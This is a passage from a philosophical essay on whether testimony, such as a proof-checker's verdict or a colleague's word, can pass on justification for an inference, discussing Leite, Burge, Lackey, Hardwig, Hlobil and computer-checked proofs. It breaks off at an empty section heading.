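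Fumerton's solution is that people can know some links without inferring them. He finds this idea in John Maynard Keynes's 1921 work on probability, which holds that one proposition can make another probable in much the way that one proposition entails another, and that a person can know that it does just by thinking about the two. The student learned the checker's pass rates from experience, but experience did not teach her that a long record of correct verdicts makes the next one likely to be correct. On Fumerton's account, she has to appreciate a link of this kind for herself. A verifier can then give her any number of links between mathematical claims, but she cannot get all her links from verifiers.

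Leite thinks that the regress can stop without such insight. Most people see at a glance that this argument is valid: Xanthippe is a human being; if she is a human being, she was born; so she was born. Some could defend that judgment by working out a truth table (a chart of when "if" sentences are true), while others have only been taught to recognise modus ponens and told that all arguments of that form are valid. But most have not yet based their judgment on either defence. Leite suggests that the judgment is justified partly because they have such reasons available, even though they did not infer the judgment from them. Since they have made no inference, the second clause does not apply and the regress does not begin. On this account, something a person learned from a teacher can help to justify her beliefs about links without being a premise for them.

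Internalists about logic hold that people are entitled to draw conclusions from premises they accept because they know logical laws. Philie (2007), in *Carroll's Regress and the Epistemology of Logic*, defends a version of this view. Carroll's regress seems to show that knowing a law cannot justify the move from premises to conclusion. That would leave either externalism, on which something other than the reasoner's knowledge of the laws makes her inference a good one, or scepticism about whether anything does. Philie argues that neither is satisfactory and proposes a form of internalism that he thinks the regress does not affect. Demont (2008), in *Reconsidering the Epistemology of Deductive-Inferential Validity*, raises a similar worry about externalism, arguing that being justified in inferring by a logical law is worthless to someone who cannot also justify the claim that the inference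 is valid.

If Philie is right that this sort of knowledge matters, can people get it from others? Besson (2010), in *Propositions, Dispositions and Logical Knowledge*, argues that knowing a logical rule is knowing a proposition, against the common view that it is fundamentally a disposition to infer by the rule. People can learn propositions by being told them. But Harry believed, on good authority, the law that Kripke told him, and it did not help him with the raven. So even if knowing a law is necessary for a justified inference, it is not enough.

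### Whether the link becomes a premise

Inferential internalists have to keep the linking claim out of the premises, or they will face the same regress of premises as Achilles. Leite insists that they can. Someone who infers that a solution is acidic from the fact that litmus paper turned red believes that red litmus is good evidence of acid. She relies on this belief when she uses her premise, but it is not another premise. The difference is easiest to see in a formal proof, where the premises are lines from which a student derives other lines, and the rules determine which derivations she may make.

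Boghossian objected in 2003 that a belief about validity could bear on the conclusion only through a further inference. The reasoner would have to think that her original inference is valid, that anyone who knows this and is justified in believing the premises is justified in inferring the conclusion, and that she is therefore justified in inferring it. This further inference itself uses modus ponens, so it cannot explain what justifies inferring by modus ponens. Leite replies that people who reason carefully usually think about the evidence, not about whether they are entitled to draw conclusions from it. On his view, a person's conclusion is justified only if she has a justified belief in the link between premises and conclusion. She has to take account of this belief as she reasons, but need not infer anything from it.

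Leite also offers a test based on which questions people can sensibly ask. If someone gives p as her reason for believing q, others can ask whether p supports q. They cannot sensibly ask whether "p, and p supports q" supports q unless she gave that whole combination as her reason. The student does fairly well on this test, because her answers follow the usual pattern of giving a reason and then defending its relevance. If a friend asks why she thinks n is even, she can say that n² is even. If the friend asks why that matters, she can say that the checker told her it settles the question.

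But she would give the same answers if she were using the linking claim as a premise and had left it unstated, as people often do. Asking what would happen if she lost one of her beliefs doesn't help either, because Leite concedes that a rational person who stopped believing either the premise or the linking claim would normally give up the conclusion or look for other support. And the student could easily have used the linking claim as a premise, since she can already infer by modus ponens.

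Which inference she made matters little to whether her belief about n is justified, since with the invented figures the link is about 93% likely to hold in either case. But it is crucial to whether she made the inference that the checker endorsed, and a justified belief in the linking claim does not settle that. Leite says that recognising the relevance of a link cannot consist only in having a belief about it, because the reasoner would then need another belief about the relevance of that belief. She also needs to be able to move from premise to conclusion in light of what she believes about the link.

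## The view that testimony passes on the speaker's own justification

On Fumerton's account, the student defends the linking claim by arguing that the checker is usually right. The algebra that convinced the checker is not part of the student's justification and only helps to explain the checker's good record. Many philosophers, however, think that if a speaker has good grounds for what she says and a hearer believes her, the hearer's belief can acquire the justification that the speaker's belief already had.

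This is the transmission view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on testimony divides the version about knowledge into two claims. First, if a speaker knows something, and a hearer believes it on the speaker's word with no unanswered reason for doubt, then the hearer knows it too. Second, a hearer can get knowledge from testimony only if the speaker has it. So a student can know from a checker's word that her step is valid if the checker knows it is, but not if the checker only guessed correctly this time.

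### What the hearer receives

The most discussed version of this view starts from long proofs. In *Content Preservation*, Burge (1993) agrees with Descartes that someone who deduces a result from evident mathematical premises knows it by demonstration, although long deductions are more open to error. He also thinks that such knowledge is a priori, by which he means that none of its justifying force comes from sense experience. But a mathematician at line forty of a proof usually relies on her memory of line three. If "my memory is reliable" were one of her premises, her proof would depend on a fact about her own psychology, and most long proofs would be partly empirical.

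Burge answers that memory is "purely preservative". It keeps line three available, with whatever justification it had, and adds nothing. As Malmgren (2006) explains in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, Burge thinks the same of the hearing and reading by which people normally take in testimony. On his view, they carry a belief and its justification from one person to another, much as memory carries them from one day to the next.

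The hearer also contributes some warrant, which is Burge's general word for whatever makes a belief epistemically proper. Malmgren (2013), in *A Priori Testimony Revisited*, describes two default entitlements that Burge gives the hearer, one to rely on her understanding of what she hears and one to rely on the rationality of its source. An entitlement is a warrant that a person can have without being able to say what it is, and the hearer has these two unless something gives her reason for doubt. They provide some warrant even if the speaker has none, and even if she only hallucinated the speaker. When the speaker does have a warrant, it combines with the hearer's own to form what Burge calls her extended warrant. For the hearer to have knowledge, someone in the chain of testimony must also know the claim by some means other than testimony.

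So the student could know the linking claim a priori on the checker's word, because the checker knows it by algebra. But her knowledge could easily stop being a priori. In Malmgren's example, professor X tells her a theorem he has just proved, and professor Y warns her that X is highly unreliable. Later she catches Y spreading lies about X. On Burge's account she now knows the theorem, but not a priori, because she has to rely on what she observed about Y to dismiss the warning.

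Frederick Schmitt makes the hearer's dependence more explicit. His *Justification, sociality, and autonomy* (1987) opposes both an extreme and a mild form of individualism about justification. The extreme form, in the tradition of Locke, requires first-hand justification for every belief, which rules out justified belief based on testimony. The mild form, in the tradition of Hume, lets people believe what they hear if they are justified in believing that a reliable source said it. Schmitt thinks even the mild form requires the individual to supply too much. In later work, discussed in Peet and Pitcovski's *Lost in Transmission*, he holds that the hearer's belief rests on "the very grounds" on which the speaker's belief rests, so the student's belief would rest on algebra she has never seen.

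### When the speaker's justification is an inference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the inheritance view and illustrates it with a case from David Owens. One person proves a theorem by impeccable reasoning and tells another that it is true. According to Owens, the hearer's belief is also based on that reasoning.

A proof has premises and inferential steps as well as a conclusion, and the prover in this case asserts only the conclusion. It is hard to believe that the hearer gets the premises too, since she may never have heard of them and may lack the concepts to understand them. Suppose that the proof uses a lemma about elliptic curves, and that both people read next year that the lemma is false. The prover will immediately doubt the theorem, but the hearer will go on believing it because nobody told her that it depends on the lemma. If her belief is based on the lemma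 at all, it is only in an unusual sense, through somebody else's reasoning. An inheritance theorist can accept this and say that her belief has lost its support without her being able to tell.

The checker's case is different because the checker asserted only that "n is even" follows from "n² is even", which can be true even if n² is odd. The checker may not have read the student's earlier lines and may have no opinion on whether n² is even. If so, the checker has no justification for "n is even" to pass on. The student gets at most a justification for the linking claim, and she has to supply the premise and draw the conclusion herself. If the checker had told her that n is even, she would have a justification for believing it that need not depend on her work on n².

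The student doesn't acquire the checker's inference in either case, and Burge's account doesn't imply that she does. What Burge calls a justification consists of reasons available to the person who has it. Malmgren points out that, on his account, testimony can apparently turn a justification into an entitlement. The student's warrant may be as strong as the checker's, even though only the checker can produce the algebra.

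Part of the appeal of Burge's view, Malmgren suggests, comes from comparing testimony with reading a proof. The marks on the page help the reader to reach a warrant that exists independently of them, and her eyesight is not one of her reasons for believing the theorem. This describes the student who did the algebra for herself very well. It doesn't describe the student who took the checker's word, since she has reached no proof. (Whether people can acquire *understanding* on someone's word is a separate question.)

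### Speakers who lack what their hearers gain

Jennifer Lackey has devised well-known counterexamples to the claim that hearers can gain from testimony only the knowledge or justification that the speaker has. In one described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a creationist called Stella teaches biology from standard textbooks. She tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, which she doesn't believe and therefore doesn't know. Her pupils believe her and seem to come to know it. Similarly, someone marking the student's work from an answer key could give her knowledge that he lacks. He might think that the step from n² to n is a fallacy, but tick it because the key marks it as valid.

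Burge can deal with these examples because he requires only that someone along the chain has the knowledge, and whoever wrote the textbook and the key presumably does. In another of Lackey's examples, the chain starts with the speaker. An eye doctor tells Persia, wrongly, that her eye drops will make her vision unreliable for three hours. She ignores him, sees a badger in the car park, and later tells her friend Fred about it. Given what the doctor said, she was not justified in believing her eyes. But her eyes were working well, and Fred, who knows nothing about the drops, seems to be justified in believing her.

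Peet and Pitcovski reject transmission views, but they don't think Lackey's cases refute the core idea, because the speaker may still have some justification for the hearer to acquire. A transmission theorist could say that Persia passes on the support from what she saw but not the doctor's warning. This is plausible, but it changes the view, because Fred now receives some of Persia's grounds rather than the standing her belief had, and those grounds support his belief more than they supported hers.

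Nick Leonard describes a case that is a problem for this view even though every speaker is fully justified. Two detectives are investigating the theft of a curry. Dell has excellent evidence that Steph did it alone, and Doris has excellent evidence that Seth did it alone. Each tells a third person only that there was exactly one thief, and she is surely justified in believing it. But if she had inherited both detectives' evidence, she would have a strong case against Steph and a strong case against Seth, which is not good evidence that there was only one thief.

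### Second opinions

Peet and Pitcovski argue from what hearers may reasonably do. A patient has one of two conditions, one requiring the amputation of an arm and the other the amputation of a leg. Without the right treatment, he will lose all four limbs within a month. A respected doctor tells him that he needs the arm amputated. Another doctor is in the next room, and he would lose nothing by asking for her opinion. It would be irrational to have the surgery without asking her.

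They then add that the patient's father is a mob boss who will kill any doctor who recommends the wrong treatment, so the first doctor has even more at stake than the patient. But she has spent a year on his case, run every test and read every relevant article, and her evidence is so overwhelming that she can rationally give her verdict without consulting anyone. If the patient acquired her justification by believing her, he could rationally go to surgery without consulting anyone either. But it still seems reckless of him not to ask next door, because he doesn't know about her year of work. So he has not acquired her justification.

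A transmission theorist might reply that only part of the doctor's justification reaches the patient. Peet and Pitcovski think Schmitt could say this by holding that a speaker passes on only the reasons without which she would not have spoken. They answer that the doctor might have kept quiet had any one of her reasons been missing. Another reply is that the patient loses his entitlement to accept the first doctor's opinion if a second opinion is available. To block this reply, Peet and Pitcovski suppose that he hears about the second doctor only after accepting what the first one said.

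The argument depends on the assumption that what people may rationally do depends only on their epistemic state and their practical circumstances. A transmission theorist could deny this and hold that the patient has a very strong justification that he may not rationally act on. Peet and Pitcovski doubt that much would be left of the notion of justification if it had so little to do with rational action.

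The student is in a similar position. The checker has just gone through a two-line proof and would gain almost nothing by asking a colleague. But with the invented pass rates, a second, independent checker would raise the chance that the student's step is valid from about 93% to about 99%. If she had acquired all of the first checker's justification, the second checker would have made little difference.

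### Whether believing a speaker is itself an inference

If the hearer doesn't get the speaker's justification, she must have one of her own. Fumerton thinks she gets it by reasoning about the speaker, while Graham, in *What's Wrong With Testimony?*, thinks she can have it without doing so. Someone who seems to see a blue sphere has some justification for believing there is one, even if she has never considered whether her eyes are reliable. Graham holds that understanding a speaker to assert something gives the hearer justification in the same way, provided that people's assertions and her ability to understand them are in fact reliable in normal conditions. He suggests that assertions are reliable partly because people tell the truth to their relatives and collaborators, and want to be known for it. On this view, the hearer gets a new justification from understanding the assertion, and the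 checker's algebra matters only because it helps make the assertion reliable.

Graham and Burge agree that a hearer need not infer what she is told from the fact that someone told her. Malmgren argues, against Burge, that the hearer's warrant includes her belief that the source said it. In her view, anyone who justifiably believes something on testimony is also justified in believing that her source said it. The hearer also believes what she was told partly because she believes the source said it, and the fact that someone said something is often a good reason to believe it. Since people learn who said what by perception, Malmgren concludes that nobody has a priori knowledge by testimony.

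Rudy-Hiller (2024), in *Testimony and inferential justification*, uses a test from Malmgren's later work. One belief is probably inferred from another if being justified in the first requires being justified in the second, but not vice versa. In one example, Andrew is on his way to the dining hall when Sandra says, "Too late, Andrew," and he immediately believes that the food is gone and the hall is closed. His belief passes the test because he is justified in holding it only if he is justified in believing that she said those words. But he could not produce an argument from her words to his belief. He would need premises about Sandra, the setting and what people usually mean by such remarks, and he may never have had any justification for some of them. Rudy-Hiller concludes that testimonial beliefs are inferentially justified in a broad sense, which does not require the supporting states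 to be premises of a good argument, or even conscious.

How a hearer arrives at her belief seems to affect whether it is justified. Smith (2023), in *Doxastic Justification and Testimonial Beliefs*, imagines someone who overhears a speaker say that the Jaguars won a football game. She reasons that if they won, the speaker would have said so; the speaker did say so; so they won. This is a fallacy, and Smith argues that a belief formed this way is not justified, however trustworthy the speaker was. He thinks hearers always base testimonial beliefs on background information as well as on the speaker's words, usually without noticing, and so can always make a mistake in doing so.

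Rudy-Hiller's broad sense of "inferential" covers much more than inference as Boghossian understands it. Andrew may have no view about what supports what, and Rudy-Hiller allows that even perceptual beliefs may turn out to have similar relations to other mental states. But whether believing a speaker always involves an inference makes little difference to the student's case. If it does, she has made an inference from "the checker said so", but the checker endorsed a different inference, from "n² is even".

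Philosophers also use the word "transmission" for a relation within one person's reasoning. Crispin Wright has asked when a warrant for the premises of an argument gives the reasoner a warrant for its conclusion. Suppose the student lists thirty steps, notes that the checker passed all of them and that all of them were valid, and concludes that the checker is very accurate. If she believes the steps were valid only because the checker passed them, her argument gives her no warrant for its conclusion, even though its premises support it. She needed a warrant for trusting the checker before she could have one for the premises. This failure concerns the order in which one person acquires her warrants, and it would also arise if she tested a thermometer against its own readings. In *Warrant for Nothing* (2004), Wright also warns that he and Burge use "entitlement" in different senses. Wright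 uses it in a response to scepticism, according to which people can have a warrant for some basic assumptions without having evidence for them.

### Theorems that people cite without reading the proof

Anyone with enough training can check a mathematical proof, but *Why do we believe theorems?* (2014) observes that mathematicians often have to form a belief about a result without access to its proof. They then rely on indirect ways of becoming convinced. Andersen and colleagues, whose work the Diversity Reading List's *Epistemic dependence* summarises, argue that a mathematician who wants to use a result without checking its proof has much to gain from requiring that several experts have checked it. This is reasonable if she has only testimony to go on, but it would be harder to see why she should wait for the other experts if the first one's word gave her the full support of the proof.

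In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) describes work in which nobody could check everything. His example is a paper on charmed particles with 99 authors. About fifty physicists collected the data, and five groups in different places then measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate the 47 they were looking for. Hardwig says that many authors of such a paper will not know where a given number in it came from.

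Hardwig gives a simplified version of such a collaboration. A knows m, and B knows n. C accepts m on A's word and also knows that m implies o. D gets n from B and o from C, and knows that n and o together imply p. E only hears from D that p is true. C infers o and D infers p, so somebody makes each inference in the chain. But nobody has all the evidence, and E has inferred nothing about the subject. He thinks that people must still count p as known, unless they are willing to say that most science is not knowledge. Either D and E know p "vicariously", without having the evidence for it, or the only knower is the group.

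Peet and Pitcovski list Hardwig among the transmission theorists, but this fits his 1985 paper badly. He says that if B has good reason to think that A has evidence for p, then B has a good reason to believe p, but that reason is not evidence for p. Hearing about A's evidence does not strengthen the case for p. This is compatible with the rise in the student's probabilities when the checker passed her step. The pass gave her more reason to believe the step but added nothing to the *mathematical* case for it, which was already conclusive. Hardwig leaves room for dispute over the word "evidence" and insists only that B's reasons depend on A's.

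In *Believing on Trust*, Kappel (2014) finds it sometimes unclear what Hardwig is claiming, and tries to specify what must be true of people in a social system for trust to give them doxastic justification. Such an account would explain how E can be justified in believing p without treating D's reasoning as part of E's basis for the belief.

### Proofs that a program has checked

In Hardwig's chains of appeals, someone must eventually have the evidence or the whole chain is unsound, but computers make it possible that nobody has it. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. It relied on a computer to go through more cases than people could check by hand. Thomas Tymoczko argued that this was a new and empirical method of proof. According to Wong, Detlefsen and Luker replied that ordinary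 proofs are typically empirical too by Tymoczko's standard. Wong rejects a line of thought common to both arguments, and uses Burge's work to argue that experience may merely *enable* people to know a theorem through a computer, as it does when they read a proof. *The epistemological status of computer-assisted proofs* (2008) likewise argues that such proofs need not be empirical just because they are too long for anyone to survey or because the computer might have made a mistake.

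Burge argued in 1998 that people can get a priori knowledge from the report of Appel and Haken's computer. On this view, a computer running such a program carries out the kinds of steps that mathematicians do, so people can rely on its output much as they rely on a rational speaker. Davey accepts this for Appel and Haken's program but not for today's language models, which are too opaque for anyone to say that they merely automate human mathematical reasoning. He argues that people can still get a priori knowledge from such a model if it is attached to a proof-checker that automates human ways of checking proofs.

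Lean is a proof-checker of this kind. An author, human or machine, writes a proof in Lean's formal language, and Lean accepts it only if every step follows by fixed rules. In October 2026 OpenAI released mathematical manuscripts that one of its models had written, many of them with Lean proofs. Suppose a reader can understand the theorem in one of these manuscripts but not the proof, and sees a certificate that Lean accepted the proof. The certificate covers only the theorem as stated in Lean's language, so the reader also relies on whoever made sure that it matches the theorem in the manuscript.

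Fumerton would say she can justify her belief by arguing from Lean's reliability, which she knows about from experience. Graham could say she has a new justification of her own, if a certificate is enough like an assertion. If it is not, she relies on Lean as she would on a measuring instrument. On Burge's and Davey's accounts, she may know the theorem a priori, because the program has carried out reasoning she is entitled to rely on.

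Owens and Schmitt have more difficulty. If nobody has read the proof, nobody has grounds for the theorem that the reader could inherit. They could say that Lean has grounds for believing the theorem, but this is odd because Lean arguably believes nothing. The people who wrote Lean have good grounds for trusting its rules, but they may never have heard of this theorem. If the reader knows that the theorem is true, her knowledge seems to begin with her. In that case, the claim that testimony never creates knowledge is either false or doesn't apply to certificates.

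### Whether the believer has to make the inference

None of these accounts implies that the reader has inferred the theorem from its axioms. She is like Boghossian's person who goes straight from the Peano axioms to Fermat's Last Theorem, except that she has a good reason to believe that the proof exists. So a person can be justified in believing a conclusion that someone or something else derived, without deriving it herself. It is less clear whether that derivation can itself justify her belief.

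Burge's comparison with memory gives the best reason to think that testimony can pass on the speaker's own justification. A mathematician who proved a lemma ten years ago and has forgotten how can still rely on it. It would be strange to say that she now believes it only because she used to be careful. If an inference she can no longer reconstruct still justifies her belief, perhaps someone else's inference could justify it too.

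But suppose she has forgotten the lemma, and finds it in an old notebook with the word "proved" beside it in her handwriting. She would want to know how careful she was back then, as she would with anyone else's notebook. The inference was hers in both cases, so the difference seems to be that she remembered the lemma in one and had to read about it in the other. If so, memory preserves something that testimony does not. Malmgren agrees, and denies that her objection to a priori knowledge by testimony applies to memory.

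Schmitt can still insist that one person's belief may be based on another person's reasons. The checker's algebra would then fully support the student's belief. But if the student later inferred that n is divisible by 4 because n² is, nothing she had acquired from the checker would help her see her mistake.

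## The view that nobody can infer on another's word

Hlobil argues that a student who learns none of the checker's algebra can't gain the checker's ability to go straight from "n² is even" to "n is even" by accepting testimony. He claims that she can't make the inference on that basis at all, not that it would be unjustified, so a better checker wouldn't help her make it.

### The weather and the induction students

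Hlobil's main example has two premises:

1. It will neither snow nor rain.
2. If it doesn't snow, it will be sunny unless it rains.
3. Therefore, it will be sunny.

One person makes this inference in a single step and expresses it to another, who trusts him and believes both premises but can't see how the conclusion follows. Hlobil thinks the listener clearly can't make the same inference just by accepting what he hears. Otherwise people could reproduce Gödel's most remarkable reasoning by taking his word for it. The listener could accept that 1 and 2 together imply 3 and use that as a further premise, but he would then be inferring from three premises, while the speaker inferred from two.

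This is why Hlobil's three conditions are so strict. A hearer who used the testimony as an extra premise would be making a different inference from the speaker's, and if the testimony helped her realise something for herself, she would have needed it only as a catalyst. Beliefs acquired by testimony usually meet similar conditions, so these demands are not unique to inference. Someone who learns from a friend that sexism is rampant in a certain factory would not otherwise have believed it, believes exactly what the friend said, and didn't work it out on her own.

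Hlobil doesn't think this is just a limitation of human psychology. He considers students who follow a recipe for proofs by mathematical induction without understanding it. Such a proof shows that a claim holds for the number 1, and that whenever it holds for one whole number it holds for the next, and concludes that it holds for every whole number from 1 up. In his view, these students aren't yet reasoning by induction. A creature that supposedly infers by accepting testimony might be like the students before they understand induction, in which case it isn't inferring. Or it might be like them afterwards, in which case it understands the matter for itself and isn't relying merely on testimony. Hlobil can't make sense of a creature that is like neither.

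He also thinks that what the listener lacks is cognitive, in a broad sense, because an explanation can supply it. Someone could point out that premise 2 amounts to "if it doesn't snow and doesn't rain, it will be sunny". The listener might then see how the conclusion follows and draw it without taking anyone's word for the connection.

### Five explanations that Hlobil rejects

Inferring is an action, and nobody can perform an action for someone else, but Hlobil is surely right that this doesn't explain why nobody can infer on another's word. Judging is also an action, and people make judgments of their own all the time by accepting what others say. The student wants to make an inference of her own, and the question is why the checker's word doesn't enable her to.

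Another possibility is that inference requires belief in the premises to cause belief in the conclusion in the right way, and testimony can't set up that causal relation. Hlobil replies that explanations evidently can, and asks why testimony can't. He thinks the obvious answer is that explanations let people see how the premises and the conclusion are connected. Hlobil's reply is weaker here, because an explanation might work in a more ordinary way, by breaking one step into several that the listener could already take.

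A third suggestion is that inference is like aesthetic judgment. A person who has never seen *Guernica* can believe on good authority that it is a great painting, but in an important sense she has not made an aesthetic judgment, since such judgments have to come from one's own experience. Hlobil objects that it isn't obvious why inference should have to come from the reasoner's own experience, but he goes on to recommend a theory of inference that would make the comparison true.

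Ram Neta holds that an inference is a judgment partly about the thinker's own beliefs. In judging "P, and therefore Q", she judges that her belief in P justifies her belief in Q. That depends on what her belief in Q is based on, and she may seem to know this better than anyone else, so perhaps she shouldn't take another's word for it. Hlobil answers that this could only make inferring on testimony irrational, not impossible. If this were the only obstacle, a gullible student could infer on the checker's word. In a companion paper, *Inferring by Attaching Force* (2019), Hlobil also doubts that people always know best what their beliefs are based on. Someone who has forgotten her original evidence might reasonably believe an epistemologist who tells her how beliefs like hers are usually justified.

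The last explanation denies that there is anything to explain. It holds that "P, therefore Q" tells the hearer that if P then Q, so a hearer who infers Q by modus ponens makes the same inference the speaker expressed. Hlobil finds this implausible because "It is a bird, so it can fly" would then never express the one-premise inference it seems to express. An opponent could accept that result, but Hlobil adds that a hearer who didn't see how the conclusion of a modus ponens follows couldn't get *that* inference by testimony either. The example of Carroll's Tortoise gives this reply considerable support.

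### What it is to see that a conclusion follows

Hlobil concludes that the *intuitional construal* of the Taking Condition best explains his observation. On this view, the taking is an intuition or seeming that the premises support the conclusion. People can't acquire seemings just by accepting statements, so if every inference requires one, nobody can infer just by accepting testimony.

In *The Rational Roles of Intuition*, Chudnoff contrasts two mathematical claims. The first is that if a is less than 1, then 2 − 2a is greater than 0. Most people can see this after a moment's thought. As a grows, 2 − 2a shrinks, but it stays above 0 until a reaches 1. The second claim is that √7 + √10 is greater than √3 + √17, which most people could assess only by calculation or testimony. Chudnoff presents the second claim as true, but it is false as printed, since the left side is about 5.81 and the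 right side about 5.86. A reader who takes it on trust has no sense that anything is wrong, but would notice a similar slip in the first claim.

*Inferential Seemings*, also by Chudnoff, applies the contrast to inference. A textbook derives the number of ways to choose r things from n. There are n(n − 1)…(n − r + 1) ways to choose them in order, and this counts each group r! times (r! is r × (r − 1) × … × 1). Choosing three things from ten, for example, gives 720 ordered choices, which count each group six times, so there are 120 groups. The textbook then moves in one line to the general formula n!/((n − r)! r!). A reader who doesn't follow the algebra may accept the formula anyway. Chudnoff says this reader has taken out "an additional epistemic loan", perhaps from the textbook's author. Then she notices that 10 × 9 × 8 is 10! divided by 7!, and that the same trick works for any n and r.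 Now she can believe the formula because of the earlier steps alone.

This describes very well the difference between the student who trusts the checker and the student who does the algebra. But the philosophers Hlobil groups together may not all have it in mind. Dogramaci (2012), in *Intuitions for inferences*, argues against explaining inference by an intuition that the conclusion follows. Suppose someone believes that Jordan was injured and that if Jordan was injured, Chicago lost. She infers that Chicago lost. Dogramaci thinks we explain nothing by adding that she recognises a longer "if" sentence linking both premises to the conclusion, because she already had an "if" sentence that led there. He proposes instead a *conditional intuition*, a conscious temptation, arising directly from the considerations she starts with, to believe the conclusion. For Broome (2012), reasoning is following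 a rule, which differs from mere causation because what the reasoner does seems right to her. He adds elsewhere that she is disposed to correct herself if it doesn't seem right.

A single remark from the checker would not give the student the kind of insight Chudnoff describes. But months of ticks and crosses could easily make her feel tempted to conclude that n is even when she learns that n² is, and make that inference seem right to her. Hlobil can accept this, because he explicitly allows that people may come to take premises to support a conclusion through training in which testimony plays a crucial part. His thesis therefore applies to the student who has just heard the checker's verdict, but it doesn't rule out that the trained student is inferring.

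But it creates a difficulty about induction. After enough practice, the recipe may *seem* right to students who still can't say why it covers every number. If inference needs only a seeming, these students are reasoning by induction, contrary to what Hlobil says. If they also need to understand why the recipe works, the intuitional construal leaves out something his own example requires.

### The challenge to those who make taking a belief

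Hlobil's companion paper uses the observation about testimony to argue against the view that taking is a belief. Its example is an idealised version of a famous story. G. H. Hardy told the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan that his cab had a rather dull number, 1729. Ramanujan replied that it was the smallest number expressible as the sum of two positive cubes in two different ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³). Suppose that Ramanujan inferred this in one step from the cab's number, and that Hardy could have done the same if only he had taken the premise to support the conclusion. If this taking is a belief, Hardy can acquire it when Ramanujan tells him that the premise supports the conclusion, and he should then be able to make Ramanujan's inference. Hlobil finds that incredible, since Hardy can only make a two-premise inference that uses what Ramanujan told him.

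Someone who thinks that taking is a belief could reply that Hardy lacks something non-cognitive, such as the right disposition to move from one belief to the other. Hlobil imagines neuroscientists who install this disposition just as Ramanujan speaks. On this reply, Hardy could then infer on Ramanujan's word, which Hlobil finds no more plausible than before. But readers who don't already think that Hardy lacks an insight may well disagree. With his new disposition, Hardy goes from the cab's number to the conclusion as directly as Ramanujan does, and he believes that the number supports it, though he can't say why except by citing Ramanujan.

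An inferential internalist like Leite could resist even without the neuroscientists. Leite distinguishes between believing that a premise is relevant and using that belief as another premise, so he could say that Hardy infers from the cab's number alone and relies on Ramanujan only for its relevance. But this would make Hardy's inference the same as Ramanujan's, and the two still seem very different. Ramanujan would go on making such inferences with new numbers, while Hardy would have to ask him again each time.

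### The challenge to those who do without taking

Some philosophers, including Smithies, deny that inference requires a taking. McHugh and Way do so in *Against the Taking Condition* (2016). According to Hlobil, they have to say that the listener in the weather example lacks something non-cognitive, presumably the right causal relation between his beliefs. They must then explain why accepting testimony can't produce this relation. If the reason is merely how human minds work, then some other creature could infer by accepting testimony, and Hlobil has argued that no creature could. If it is impossible in principle, they need to say why, since one can coherently imagine testimony having any causal effect.

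They could answer that Hlobil's own conditions make it impossible to infer by merely accepting testimony. To accept testimony is to come to believe something. The new belief might serve as a premise, or it might help the hearer see the connection for herself, but Hlobil excludes both. Or hearing the words might cause her to start making the step, as Kripke's words might have jolted Harry's brain. But then the jolt would have given her the ability, and it wouldn't matter whether she accepted what she heard. So there seems to be no way to infer by merely accepting testimony, whether or not inference involves takings. Beliefs easily meet the corresponding conditions because the hearer comes to believe exactly what she accepts.

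Some of the people Hlobil criticises cannot give this reply. Those who think that taking is a belief hold that a belief about the link can contribute to an inference without being a premise, a prompt or a jolt. If so, accepted testimony can help in a further way, and they still have to explain why Hardy cannot use it in that way. Hlobil's argument is therefore a bigger problem for them than for those who reject takings altogether.

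His argument about explanations also has a weakness, which Dogramaci's work helps to show. Dogramaci calls a consequence *easy* for someone if she can infer it immediately from what she believes, and *hard* if she has to learn something else first. That dolphins are born live is an easy consequence, for most people, of the beliefs that dolphins are mammals and that all mammals are born live. That most of the first ten digits of π are odd is a hard one for Dogramaci, who says he would have to calculate the digits or learn from an expert that the answer follows from what he already knows. He counts the expert's word as one more proposition to learn first, much as Hlobil does.

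An explanation can turn a hard consequence into a series of easy ones. The listener in the weather example can presumably already split "neither snow nor rain" into two claims and use an "if" sentence. Once he has the premise in a clearer form, he can reach the conclusion by steps of these kinds. The checker's "it follows" supplies no such steps. So an explanation can succeed where an endorsement fails, even if the student never gets an intuition about the whole inference.

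Hlobil could say that people need an intuition to take the easy steps, but explanations don't help him show this. He admits that some ways of reasoning, such as modus ponens, are so basic that it is hard to see how anyone could explain them without presupposing them. He rightly insists that they may still require understanding, but he can no longer argue that they do on the grounds that an explanation would provide it.

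There seems to be no published reply devoted to Hlobil's argument, but he reports a reply from an anonymous referee. The referee suggested that the listener lacks an *inferential ability*, which explanations can pass on but testimony can't, because the ability requires a cognitive condition that testimony can't produce. Hlobil calls this suggestion promising but says it may not conflict with his view, since the condition might turn out to be an intuition. However, if the ability is just skill with easy steps, people may also acquire it by practice.

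### Whether testimony can pass on understanding

Hlobil assumes that a hearer has to understand things for herself. This is close to the standard view in social epistemology that testimony can transmit knowledge, but understanding is very difficult or impossible to pass on. Malfatti quotes Linda Zagzebski, who thinks that a good teacher can at most recreate the conditions that produce understanding and hope the student acquires it. Greco, in *Education and the Transmission of Understanding*, finds this puzzling. If understanding is just systematic knowledge of causes, and people can get knowledge from mere testimony, it is hard to see why they can't get understanding the same way.

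Malfatti (2020), in *Can Testimony Transmit Understanding?*, criticises three arguments for the standard view that it can't, one of which appeals to the greater cognitive effort that understanding demands. She defends a liberal conception of transmission that leaves room for understanding. Gilbertson (2020), in *Understanding by Testimony*, replies that one of the arguments has a stronger version that escapes her objection. He thinks this version also fails, and that the way it fails suggests that if people can't transmit understanding, the reason isn't the nature of trust. Unlike Malfatti, he also gives a positive argument that people can transmit understanding, but he concludes that a puzzle about such transmission remains.

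If they are right, the checker may be able to give the student some understanding of the step, but perhaps not the kind she needs. Suppose the checker says, "It follows because odd numbers have odd squares." The student accepts this on trust, so in one sense she now knows *why* the step is valid. She can also reason that n² isn't odd, so n isn't odd. But she has reached her conclusion by adding a premise, just as she did when the checker told her only that the step was valid. This premise is better because it also applies to other numbers.

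A stronger kind of understanding would threaten Hlobil's thesis more seriously. According to Alison Hills, understanding why something is so is partly an ability to make certain inferences about it. If testimony could transmit such understanding, a hearer would acquire inferences along with it, and Hlobil's thesis would be false. He notes in the companion paper that such understanding is hard to transmit, but he doesn't use it to explain what taking is, because an account of inference can't start from an ability to make inferences.

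### From seeing a connection to drawing the conclusion

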